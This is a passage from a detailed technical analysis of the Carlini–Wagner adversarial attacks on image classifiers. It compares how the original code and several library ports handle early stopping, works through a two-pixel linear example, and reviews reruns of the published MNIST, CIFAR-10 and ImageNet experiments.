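The flag that controls this is named `ABORT_EARLY`, as in the $L_2$ program, but it has a different meaning. Carlini's comment at the top of the file is "abort gradient descent upon first valid solution". Further down, in the description of the settings, the flag "allows early aborts if gradient descent gets stuck", which Carlini probably copied from the $L_2$ file, where the same wording appears. The first comment is correct, because the program never compares losses and only tests whether $f$ has reached its floor.

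Switching the flag off makes the $L_2$ attack slower and more thorough, but it makes the $L_0$ attack fail, because the $L_0$ program has no other way of leaving the inner search with a success. With the flag off, the program takes 1,000 steps at each of the 31 values of $c$ between 0.001 and 2,000,000, returns none of the images that fool the network along the way, and reports failure. The outer loop then has no earlier success to return.

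Stopping at the first success does less harm here than in the $L_2$ version, because freezing pixels, rather than the inner search, makes the $L_0$ distortion small. The next inner search starts from the previous successful image with the newly frozen pixels back at their original values. If this image still fools the network, the search ends at once and the outer loop freezes more pixels. Otherwise, the search has to compensate by changing the unfrozen pixels. Stopping early can still affect the result indirectly, since an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary may give a poorer ranking of the pixels than one that has converged.

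The outer loop stops when the attack fails, on the assumption that the attack needs the pixels it has just frozen, and returns the image from the round before. To make failure better evidence for that assumption, the program keeps raising $c$ until the objective gives almost no weight to distance. It also carries $c$ over from one round to the next and by default never lowers it, which Carlini describes in a comment as faster.

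Carlini and Wagner call the final set of pixels minimal but possibly not minimum. Suppose that changing pixel A alone could fool the network, and so could changing B and C together. If an early round freezes A, no later round unfreezes it, so the attack ends with two changed pixels when one would have been enough.

Starting each search from the last solution saves a lot of time, because the best image with one more frozen pixel usually looks much like the previous one. Carlini and Wagner report that this makes the $L_0$ attack about as fast as the $L_2$ attack from a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though still much slower on ImageNet.

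### The $L_\infty$ version tightens a limit

Carlini and Wagner first tried putting the $L_\infty$ norm directly in the objective, but this worked badly because the norm depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the norm's gradient reduces only the first change, so the second can grow. After one step the changes may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the search oscillates without making progress.

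Their solution was a limit $\tau$ and a penalty on every change above it:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (\delta_i - \tau)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.45$, the penalty pulls equally on both pixels in the example. The printed formula penalises only pixels that have become brighter, but the programs below use the absolute value $|\delta_i|$, which must be what Carlini and Wagner meant. The limit $\tau$ starts at 1. If every change is below $\tau$ after a minimisation, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and minimises again from the current image. Otherwise it ends. As in the $L_0$ attack, $c$ starts very low and doubles after each failure.

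Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, ported this attack to PyTorch at Johns Hopkins University. For pixels between 0 and 1, the loops are:

```
limit = 1; c = 0.001
while limit is above 1/256:
    while c is below 2,000,000:
        for up to 10,000 steps:
            take one Adam step on (c * f + penalty above the limit)
            if the image succeeds: end the inner search
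        double c
    if the inner search found nothing: return the last success
    limit = 0.9 * (the limit or the largest change, whichever is smaller)
return the last success
```

If the first successful image has a largest change of 0.30, the limit drops straight from 1 to 0.27. The inner search again stops when it succeeds, and the outer loop stops when the inner search fails. The outer loop also stops when the limit falls to 1/256, about one level of brightness in an ordinary image file, because lowering it further would gain little.

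If the port is read literally, though, it could lower $\tau$ to 1/256 in about 50 cuts while hardly changing the image. Each new search starts from the last successful image plus a little random noise. That image already fools the network, so the search will usually succeed at its first step, before the penalty has shrunk anything. The $L_0$ program avoids this problem because freezing a pixel forces it back to its original value, whereas lowering $\tau$ changes only the penalty.

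Turning off the port's early-abort flag avoids this. The inner search then continues until it runs out of steps or the whole loss is zero, meaning that the image fools the network and no change exceeds the limit. In the $L_\infty$ version, stopping on success makes sense only if an image has to meet both conditions, and Carlini and Wagner's check between minimisations imposes that requirement. Villalba's program is evidence for the order of the loops, but weaker evidence for exactly what counted as success in the original experiments.

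Other programs under the same name follow different rules. *attack_cw.py*, an $L_\infty$ attack built on the $L_2$ code of an older release of the Foolbox library, also multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 each time and stops at 1/256. But its inner search continues after success. It checks the loss every tenth of the run and ends when the loss has fallen by no more than 0.0001 since the last check. The $L_\infty$ attack in Perceptron, Baidu's robustness benchmark (Baidu, 2019), also stops when the loss plateaus. It has no $\tau$ and penalises only the largest change, an approach that Carlini and Wagner had tried and rejected.

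### Where the paper and the programs differ

The published programs are not exact transcriptions of the paper. These are the main differences for the $L_2$ and $L_0$ attacks:

| | Paper | Program |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$: rounds of search over $c$ | 20 | 9 |
| $L_2$: starting points | several, at random | the original image |
| $L_0$: first value of $c$ | 0.0001, as an example | 0.001 |
| $L_0$: largest value of $c$ | 10 billion, as an example | 2 million |
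| $L_0$: pixels frozen per round | 1 | often several |
| $L_0$: end of the inner search | not specified | first success |

The number of rounds probably matters less than the lack of random starting points. In the earlier $L_2$ example, the fourth round was the first to succeed, which left $c$ between 0.1 and 1. Repeated halving shrinks that interval to a width of about 0.03 by the end of the ninth round. Eleven more rounds would locate $c$ far more precisely than the distortion requires.

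In each round, the $L_0$ program freezes at most 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels that still differ from the original, rounded up. This limit is nine pixels when all 784 in an MNIST digit have changed and three when 100 have. Freezing several pixels at once saves many rounds. But when 12 to 44 pixels have changed, the program can freeze two at once, so a round may fail and end the attack even though freezing only one of the two would have succeeded.

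The paper and the program also seem to rank pixels differently. The paper uses the gradient of $f$, while the program uses the gradient of the whole objective, measured at the first successful image. At that image $f$ has normally reached its floor, so only the distance term contributes to the gradient, and each pixel's score is roughly the square of its change, scaled by the slope of the tanh curve. Carlini and Wagner report that ranking pixels by the size of the change alone gave 1.5 times as much $L_0$ distortion, so the published program may do somewhat worse than the attack they describe.

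Settings can change the stopping point even when the program stays the same. The sample code in *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) runs the $L_2$ attack with 1,000 steps per round instead of 10,000, so it checks for a plateau every 100 steps if the flag is on. An inactive alternative line calls the $L_0$ attack with a first $c$ of 10 and a largest $c$ of 15. Because doubling 10 would exceed that limit, this attack would try only $c = 10$ and stop the first time it failed.

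### What the same flag does in other libraries

Copies of the $L_2$ program differ in whether the early abort is on. It is off in the copy summarised above. It is on in a copy that Xu modified for the 2019 paper *Structured Adversarial Attack*, which has the same comment about stopping when there is no more improvement. The ports to other libraries also have it on, which suggests that the original did too, but anyone comparing results needs to check the copy in use.

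Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018), part of the advertorch library, keeps Carlini's plateau stop but lets a round continue if the loss has fallen by as little as 0.0001%, a hundredth of the original requirement. Baidu keeps the original threshold in its $L_2$ attack. According to a comment at the point in the code where the attack on an image succeeds, "optimization continues to minimize perturbation size".

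In MindSpore's MindArmour library, `abort_early` stops the optimization when the loss plateaus, and a separate setting, `fast`, makes the attack return the first adversarial image it finds. Both are on by default. Foolbox's documentation instead describes `abort_early` as stopping the search once it finds an adversarial image.

| $L_2$ attack in | Rounds × steps | First $c$ | Early abort | Stop on success |
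|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini (adapted copy) | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | less than 0.01% progress in a tenth of the run; off | no |
| Royal Bank of Canada | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | less than 0.0001% in a tenth; on | no |
| Baidu | 5 × 1,000 | 0.01 | less than 0.01% in a tenth; on | no |
| MindSpore | 5 × 1,000 | 0.01 | less than 0.01% in a twentieth; on | separate setting; on |
| Foolbox (documentation) | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | at the first success; on | as documented, yes |

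With MindArmour's default settings, an attack on a single image ends at the first success. The search over $c$ ends then too, so the program never tries a smaller value. A user has to turn off `fast` to run the attack that Carlini and Wagner described.

With the `fast` setting, the program returns only when every image in the batch has fooled the network at least once. Until then, it keeps working on all of them and saves the closest success for each. An easy image batched with a difficult one therefore gets many extra steps in which its distortion can shrink, but it gets none when attacked alone. As a result, the distance that the library reports for an image can depend on which other images are in its batch.

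A second peculiarity shows up when `fast` is off. Carlini's program checks after each round whether that round succeeded. MindArmour records whether an image has ever succeeded and doesn't clear the record between rounds. Suppose $c = 0.1$ fails, $c = 1$ succeeds, and the next value, 0.55, fails. Carlini's program would go up to 0.775. MindArmour counts the failed round as a success and goes down to 0.325, where the attack will probably fail again. MindArmour keeps the result of the earlier success, but the remaining rounds are likely to be wasted.

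The Foolbox documentation is a clear published example of the claim that the CW attack stops once it has fooled the classifier. According to the documentation, the flag stops the inner search when the program finds an adversarial example, without affecting the search over $c$. This description is wrong for Carlini's $L_2$ program, whether the flag is on or off, but it would fit his $L_0$ program, where a flag of the same name does this.

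The newer sentence in Foolbox's documentation may not describe Foolbox correctly either. The code in *attack_cw.py* comes from Foolbox 1.9, where, according to the description of `abort_early`, Adam stops if the loss hasn't decreased for a tenth of the run. The flag has the same description in Baidu's program, which behaves accordingly. The newer sentence is a mistake if later releases of Foolbox kept the older loop. If they changed it, each inner search ends before it can move a successful image back towards the original, so only the search over $c$ can reduce the distortion.

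The same documentation lists no setting for ending the fixed-budget attacks early. Foolbox's $L_\infty$ version of BIM takes 10 steps, each a fifth of the budget, and its $L_\infty$ version of PGD takes 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget. The user can change the number of steps.

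## A worked comparison of stopping rules on a linear classifier

The effect of a stopping rule is easiest to see on a classifier small enough to solve by hand. Take an image with two pixels and a linear classifier with two classes. Let $g$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. Suppose that $g$ is 2.5 for the original image and that changing the pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ gives

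$$g = 2.5 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$$

The attack succeeds when $g$ is below zero. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores the limits on pixel values.

The gradient of $g$ is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Moving in the opposite direction lowers $g$ by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is $2.5 / 5 = 0.5$ away, at $\delta = (-0.3, -0.4)$. No smaller $L_2$ change can fool this classifier, and a successful change must be very slightly larger because the two classes tie at exactly 0.5. DeepFool would reach the boundary in one step and then multiply the perturbation by 1.02, giving a distortion of 0.51.

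### Where the CW objective has its minimum

Moving sideways adds distance without changing $g$, so the minimum of the CW objective lies on the straight line to the nearest boundary point. If $s$ is the distance travelled along that line, the objective with $\kappa = 0$ is

$$s^2 + c \cdot \max(2.5 - 5s,\; 0)$$

Before the boundary, the objective's slope is $2s - 5c$, which is zero at $s = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, the minimum is at $s = 0.25$, where $g$ is 1.25 and the label is still correct. The minimum first reaches the boundary, $s = 0.5$, when $c = 0.2$. For any larger $c$, the objective falls until $s = 0.5$ and rises after it, so the minimum stays at the boundary.

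For any linear classifier, the threshold for $c$ is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the gradient of $g$. An image twice as far from the boundary needs a $c$ twice as large. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no labels, but it divides the threshold by ten.

Setting $\kappa = 1$ moves the target to $g = -1$. The distance becomes $3.5 / 5 = 0.7$ and the threshold becomes $2 \times 0.7 / 5 = 0.28$. With $c = 0.24$, the minimum is at 0.6, where $g = -0.5$. That image fools the classifier, but it counts as a failure because $g$ has not reached $-1$.

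### The same image under FGS and BIM

FGS with a budget of 0.5 lowers both pixels by 0.5, because both have positive gradients. The $L_2$ distortion is $0.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, about 41% more than the minimum.

Most of that excess comes from the budget and very little from the direction. FGS ends at $g = -1$, and the CW attack with $\kappa = 1$ reaches the same margin with an $L_2$ distortion of 0.7. The smallest budget with which FGS reaches the boundary is $2.5 / 7 \approx 0.357$, which gives an $L_2$ distortion of 0.505, only 1% above the minimum. No attack can reach the boundary with an $L_\infty$ change smaller than 0.357. The $L_\infty$ version of DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gives the same value. It divides $g$ by the sum of the absolute gradients instead of by their $L_2$ length.

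BIM moves in the same direction as FGS because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers $g$ by 0.7, taking it from 2.5 to 1.8, 1.1, 0.4 and then $-0.3$. The attack first succeeds at step 4, with an $L_2$ distortion of 0.566. If it continues, step 5 reaches the edge of the budget and increases the distortion by a quarter, to 0.707. Clipping keeps the distortion there for any remaining steps.

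### Running the CW search past its first success

We run plain gradient descent on the CW objective, with $c = 1$ and a step size of 0.02, changing the pixels directly. While the classifier still labels the image correctly, each step multiplies the distance by 0.96 and adds 0.1. Once the attack has succeeded, the classification term is flat, so each step only multiplies the distance by 0.96.

| Step | $L_2$ distortion | $g$ | Fooled? |
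|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4616 | 0.192 | no |
| 6 | 0.5431 | −0.216 | yes |
| 7 | 0.5214 | −0.107 | yes |
| 8 | 0.5005 | −0.003 | yes |
| 9 | 0.4805 | 0.097 | no |
| 10 | 0.5613 | −0.306 | yes |

A program that stops at the first success returns the image from step 6. Its distortion is about 8.5% larger than the 0.5005 it would have reached after two more steps. At step 9 the image crosses back over the boundary, and at step 10 the classification term pushes it out again. With a fixed step size, this oscillation never ends.

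Suppose the run is 100 steps long and uses the plateau stop from Carlini's $L_2$ program, which compares losses every tenth of a run. The loss happens to fall at every check from step 10 to step 60, going from 0.315 to 0.250. At step 70 the image is on the wrong side of the boundary and the loss is 0.291, so the run ends. The closest success, found at step 60, is at a distance of 0.5004, and the remaining 30 steps would not have improved on it. The image at step 100 would have been at 0.554, farther than the first success. This is one more reason for the program to save the closest image during the run.

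How much extra distortion results from stopping at the first success depends heavily on $c$. With $c = 10$ and the same step size, the first step moves the image to a distance of 1, twice the minimum. If the search continues, it reduces the distortion to 0.520 by step 17. With $c = 0.25$, the first success takes 40 steps, but its distortion is 0.503, so continuing could reduce it very little. A program that ends each inner search at the first success can therefore still get close to the minimum on this classifier, provided its outer search finds a small enough $c$.

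Smaller steps help BIM in the same way. With a step size of 0.01, it first succeeds at iteration 36 with an $L_2$ distortion of 0.509, which is lower than that of the first success in the CW run with $c = 1$. On a linear classifier, both searches move in a good direction, and the only extra distortion from stopping on success is the overshoot of the last step.

| Attack | Final $g$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
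|---|---|---|---|
| CW minimum, $c = 0.1$ (fails) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| CW minimum, $c$ of 0.2 or more | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| CW minimum, $\kappa = 1$, $c$ of 0.28 or more | −1 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| CW descent, first success (step 6) | −0.216 | 0.543 | 0.434 |
| CW descent, step 8 | −0.003 | 0.5005 | 0.4004 |
| DeepFool | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.408 |
| FGS, budget 0.5 | −1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| FGS, smallest budget that reaches the boundary | 0 | 0.505 | 0.357 |
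| BIM, step 0.1, first success (step 4) | −0.3 | 0.566 | 0.4 |
| BIM, step 0.1, run to the end | −1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

The CW solution and the halted BIM run both have an $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.4, but BIM's $L_2$ distortion is 13% larger. Neither achieves the smallest possible $L_\infty$ distortion, because the CW attack does not minimize $L_\infty$ and BIM's steps were too large for it to stop near the minimum.

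### From two pixels to a deep network

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, in which the only non-linear operation between layers replaces negative numbers with zero. The logits of such a network are linear within each of a finite number of regions of image space. The arithmetic above therefore holds exactly, with more pixels, as long as the search stays inside one region and the same class stays in second place.

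The threshold for $c$ also exists outside the two-pixel example, but its value varies widely. Rony ran the CW attack on MNIST and found that the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to $2^5$, or 32. We would expect a wide range from the two-pixel formula, because the distance to the boundary and the steepness of the logits both differ between images.

In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) derive a value of $c$ that is always large enough for ReLU networks. It has the same form as the threshold above, but uses the longest distance possible within the pixel limits and the shortest gradient of any region touching the boundary. For the two-pixel classifier, this value is $2\sqrt{2} / 5 \approx 0.57$, nearly three times the threshold for the image.

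They also prove that the oscillation can die out. The proof covers the $L_2$ attack with plain projected gradient descent and requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Under these and some technical conditions, a successful run converges to a stationary point on the boundary, meaning a point where the push and the pull on the image balance. It can't settle beyond the boundary because the pull towards the original still acts there, as at steps 6 to 8. But convergence may be slow. In a test with two-dimensional inputs and a network of eight hidden neurons, Rottmann and colleagues found that the attack had not quite settled after 2,048 steps.

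Rony's own attack uses the oscillation and drops $c$. It reduces the distance by a fixed percentage after a success and increases it by the same percentage after a failure. With 5%, one reduction and one increase multiply the distance by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$. The image therefore crosses the boundary at a slightly different distance each time, and the attack keeps the closest success.

The example favors FGS and BIM because its two gradients, 3 and 4, are nearly equal, so moving both pixels by the same amount is almost the best direction in $L_2$. Suppose that 1% of an image's pixels have equally large gradients and the others have tiny ones. FGS would move all of them, and on a linear classifier its $L_2$ distortion at the boundary would be about ten times the minimum. Taking smaller steps or stopping earlier couldn't remove this excess distortion.

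When the boundary is curved, a search can cross it farther from the original image than necessary. At the closest boundary point, the change to the image has to be perpendicular to the boundary. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this condition to improve DeepFool with an extra projection step. On the two-pixel classifier, the CW search meets the condition from its first step. On a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so a search can cross the boundary at an angle. If the change is 30 degrees away from perpendicular and the boundary is roughly flat nearby, the crossing point is about 15% farther away than necessary. At 45 degrees the excess is 41%. Taking smaller steps up to the crossing doesn't help, but continuing afterwards can, because the CW search then moves along the boundary towards a closer point.

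Continuing doesn't help when the search has headed for the wrong part of the boundary. A third class is enough to show this. Let the correct class lead it by

$$h = 3 + 8\delta_1 - 6\delta_2$$

The gradient of $h$ has length 10, so this second boundary is 0.3 away. An untargeted CW attack lowers the smallest lead over any other class, which is $g$ at 2.5. Moving towards the first boundary leaves $h$ at 3, so $h$ never becomes the smaller lead, and the search oscillates around 0.5 however long it runs. DeepFool would find the closer boundary because it divides each lead by the length of its gradient. A targeted CW attack on each class in turn would also find it, but this requires a separate search for each class.

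Targeted attacks on real networks also get caught in local minima. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much distortion this adds on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They started from CW images and used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial image exists within a given distance or produces one. They repeated this at smaller and smaller distances until they had located the true minimum to within 0.001. Reluplex finished for 38 of the 90 combinations of image and target, and on those the average $L_\infty$ distortion was 0.042 for the CW attack and 0.038 for the closest possible image. The average improvement was 11.6%, but in many instances it was 30% or 40%.

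Carlini and colleagues traced the worst gaps to the start of the search, when gradient descent moved away from the closest adversarial image. A small initial push in the right direction was enough for gradient descent to find that image, but random pushes helped little. This casts some doubt on the random starting points that Carlini and Wagner use against local minima in the $L_2$ attack, though the later experiment used different norms and a much smaller network. A search can also have several comparable endpoints. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's labels, converged to two different minima at similar distances over ten runs on a single image.

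Probably no fast algorithm can guarantee finding the closest adversarial image. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial image within a given distance is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof concerns the worst case and relies on networks built to encode logical puzzles, so it doesn't show how much an attack will overestimate the distance on an ordinary classifier. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for which exact distances were available, Marro and Lombardi found that the smallest distance from a pool of seven attacks was on average 2.04% to 4.65% larger than the exact one.

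## The original experiments on undefended classifiers

Carlini and Wagner had no exact minimum distances to check their results against, so they compared each version of their attack with earlier attacks built for the same norm. They compared the $L_2$ version with DeepFool, the $L_0$ version with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), and the $L_\infty$ version with FGS and BIM. They made these comparisons in 2016 and 2017, on undefended networks.

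Carlini and Wagner trained small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 99.5% and 80% respectively. The best CIFAR-10 networks of the time reached 95%, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to use the same architecture as the original work on defensive distillation, the defence they meant to test. For ImageNet, they used a pre-trained Inception v3, a much larger network.

### Choosing targets and counting successes

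The test images were the first 1,000 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, plus 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 labelled correctly. The best, average and worst cases have the same definitions as in the comparison of objectives, so finding the best and worst requires attacking every wrong class.

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes per image, too many to attack each one. Carlini and Wagner write that they tried 100 random ones and took the easiest and hardest of those. But the columns in their ImageNet table are headed "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", so it isn't certain how they obtained those results.

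Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if it reached the target class, however large the change, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean that the changes were small. The reported distortions measure the size of the changes, and each is an average over successful attacks only.

The CIFAR-10 network already mislabelled about a fifth of its test images. Carlini and Wagner point out that such images need no change in the best case. If their best-case averages count these images as zeros, the average $L_2$ distance of 0.17 for CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.21 for the images the network labelled correctly. The zeros would lower the averages of competing attacks in the same proportion.

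### The $L_2$ and $L_0$ results

DeepFool is untargeted, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with the CW attack only in the best case. Both attacks always succeeded. The mean $L_2$ distortion was 1.36 for the CW attack and 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST, 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet.

For random targets, the CW attack needed a mean $L_2$ distortion of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. The ImageNet change is larger in total than the CIFAR-10 change, but it is spread over 268,203 values instead of 3,072. The root-mean-square change per value is about 0.002 on ImageNet, 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner displayed altered CIFAR-10 images and couldn't tell any of them from the originals. On MNIST, one of the few visible $L_2$ changes made the classifier label a 7 as a 6.

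At each step, JSMA changes the pair of pixels that most raises the target's score while lowering the other classes' scores. The variant JSMA-Z computes these scores from logits, and JSMA-F computes them from probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used the implementation in CleverHans, a library of attacks, after making it 50 times faster. The table gives the mean number of changes in the best, average and worst cases.

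| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CW, $L_0$ version | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 / 56 / 180 | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |

The lead ranges from twofold in the MNIST best case to tenfold in the CIFAR-10 worst case. The CIFAR-10 figures need some care because JSMA counts a pixel's three colour values as separate changes, whereas Carlini and Wagner normally count the pixel once. They say they adjusted for this in the comparison, but they give only one figure per case.

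On ImageNet, the CW attack changed 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200, or about 6% of the image, for the hardest. Carlini and Wagner list JSMA's success rate as 0% because they judged the attack impossible to run. It would have to search all pairs of values in an ImageNet image at every step, which would take about $2^{36}$, or 69 billion, operations. They say its success rate drops sharply without this search. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which studied a defence, tested eleven attacks on undefended networks but also has no ImageNet result for JSMA, because the attack needed more memory than the machine had.

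Carlini and Wagner also repeated an earlier JSMA experiment that starts from an all-black picture and changes as few pixels as possible until the network classifies it as a given digit. People could recognise the target digit in JSMA's pictures for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but in none of the pictures made by the CW attack. This suggests that JSMA had filled in more of the digit than the classification required.

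### The $L_\infty$ results

For FGS, Carlini and Wagner searched over $\epsilon$ separately for each image and kept the smallest value that produced the target class. They did the same for BIM, with the step size fixed at 1/256, or about one level of brightness. Each entry below is a mean $L_\infty$ distortion, followed by the success rate in brackets if it was below 100%.

| Case | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
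|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | CW | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| | BIM | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
| | FGS | 0.22 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 |
| Average | CW | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| | BIM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| | FGS | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Worst | CW | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| | BIM | 0.26 | 0.023 | 0.03 (98%) |
| | FGS | none (0%) | 0.34 (1%) | none (0%) |

FGS did badly with random targets even though it could use any $\epsilon$. Raising $\epsilon$ only moves the image farther along one path, which is straight until pixels reach black or white. If that path never enters the target class, no value of $\epsilon$ works. The path reached a randomly chosen target about half the time when there were nine wrong classes, but almost never when there were 999.

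BIM, which can change direction at every step, came close to the CW attack. On CIFAR-10, their average-case results differed by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. In the CIFAR-10 best case, BIM found the smaller change, so the claim in Carlini and Wagner's abstract that their attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones doesn't hold.

The CW attack's lead looks largest on ImageNet, but the printed figures are too coarse to measure it well. If Carlini and Wagner rounded BIM's 0.01 to two decimal places, the unrounded value lies between 0.005 and 0.015, which is anywhere from slightly below the CW attack's 0.006 to more than twice it.

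Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by at most one level, or 0.004. This matches their figure for the easiest target. Their averages for random targets and for the hardest targets are about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, so many of those attacks must have changed more than the lowest bit.

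### What else differed between the attacks

Choosing $\epsilon$ for each image turned FGS and BIM into minimum-distortion attacks. This makes the distances comparable, but it doesn't show how the CW attack would rank against BIM at one budget fixed beforehand. If BIM succeeds with $\epsilon = 0.02$, the outer search tries a smaller $\epsilon$ to shrink the change, much as the CW $L_\infty$ version lowers its limit $\tau$. Given this similarity, it isn't very surprising that the two attacks ended up with similar distortions.

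The CW attack differs from DeepFool in several ways, including its objective, optimiser, repeated searches and stopping rule. In the best-case evaluation, it also keeps the closest result from searches for every wrong class. Any of these differences could have reduced the distortion. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner varied the classification term and the method of keeping pixels in range separately, but they did not test the stopping rule in this way.

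That test would have required almost no extra work. The $L_2$ program could store the distances of the first and the closest success in each round, and the difference would be the gain from continuing after the first success.

We can learn even less about stopping from the $L_0$ comparison. Both programs end a search at the first success, but the CW attack then tries again with fewer pixels, while JSMA can't drop a pixel it turns out not to need. The CW attack's tenfold lead on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on continuing the inner search after success, but probably does depend on the repeated attempts to find a smaller set.

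A later experiment does isolate the effect of the optimiser. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the CW objective. When this penalty has zero weight, their objective is the same as the CW attack's, but they minimise it by adjusting the pixels directly, without Adam or the tanh variables. Both programs keep the successful adversarial example closest to the original image. On MNIST, the mean $L_2$ distortion was 1.95 with their optimiser and 1.97 with the original one for random targets, and 2.51 and 2.64 respectively for the hardest targets. Changing the optimiser thus changed the distortion by 1% to 5%, in line with Carlini's later estimate of what each refinement had contributed.

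### Reruns by other researchers

Chen and colleagues also repeated much of the original comparison. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used network designs supplied by Carlini and Wagner and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. For ImageNet, they attacked 100 photographs, targeting nine wrong classes for each. Like Carlini and Wagner, they searched for the smallest successful $\epsilon$ for every image. FGS reached a random target 42.5% of the time on MNIST, 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet, all within about a percentage point of the original results. BIM and the CW attack always succeeded.

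Their most useful addition is an $L_2$ version of BIM, which takes ten steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign and limits the $L_2$ length of the total change. The original paper has no comparison with such an attack.

| Mean $L_2$ distortion, random targets | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 1.97 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| BIM, $L_2$ version | 2.41 | 0.49 | 2.36 |
| BIM, $L_\infty$ version | 3.47 | 0.68 | 2.08 |

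On the two small datasets, the $L_2$ version of BIM needed about a quarter more distortion than the CW attack. On ImageNet it needed more than three times as much, but that run seems to have gone poorly. The $L_\infty$ version of BIM, which doesn't try to keep the $L_2$ distance small, produced less $L_2$ distortion there. Ten steps may have been too few, given that the CW attack had up to 9,000.

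The ranking also depends on the norm used to measure distortion, because each attack looks stronger in the norm it was built for. In $L_\infty$, the CW $L_2$ attack's mean distortions were 0.51, 0.044 and 0.03, more than twice those of the $L_\infty$ version of BIM (0.23, 0.018 and 0.01).

Rony reran the untargeted comparison between the CW attack and DeepFool on the same architectures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on Inception v3, with 1,000 images each. He ported the CW attack from the original code and ran it for nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps. For DeepFool, he used the Foolbox version, limited to 100 iterations. He also attacked an undefended Wide ResNet, a larger and more modern CIFAR-10 network.

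| Network | Experiment | CW, mean $L_2$ | DeepFool, mean $L_2$ | DeepFool success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 2.11 | 100% |
| | Rony | 1.40 | 1.97 | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | Carlini and Wagner | 0.17 | 0.85 | 100% |
| | Rony | 0.154 | 0.180 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Rony | 0.134 | 0.509 | 99.3% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.91 | 100% |
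| | Rony | 0.469 | 0.380 | 98.5% |

The MNIST result holds up, and DeepFool looks even worse on that dataset because it failed on a quarter of the images. *Feature Squeezing* used the DeepFool inventors' own code, but people couldn't recognise the digits in the altered MNIST images, so the paper omits those results.

On the small CIFAR-10 network, the fivefold gap shrinks to 17%. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, and the two groups trained their networks separately, so either the program or the network could explain the difference. The Wide ResNet row shows that the network alone can have this large an effect, since DeepFool's distortion there was almost four times that of the CW attack with the same two programs and the same dataset.

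The order reverses on ImageNet, where DeepFool stopped at its first success and still needed 19% less distortion than a CW attack that could continue for tens of thousands of steps. DeepFool also had the lower median, 0.27 against 0.40, when Rony counted each failure as a very large distortion, so its few failures don't explain the difference. Continuing after success can shrink a change only as far as the rest of the search allows, and the CW attack's settings may have worked poorly on Inception v3.

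Carlini and Wagner report 0.32 for the same network, which is lower than either of Rony's figures. If they did take the closest result from 100 targeted attacks, their lower figure fits their view that a single untargeted search is faster but often less accurate.

### The effect of shorter runs

In Rony's experiments, the plateau stop reduced the CW attack's gradient computations from a possible 90,000 to an average of 54,007 on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Rony didn't run the attack without the plateau stop, so the stop's effect on distortion is unknown.

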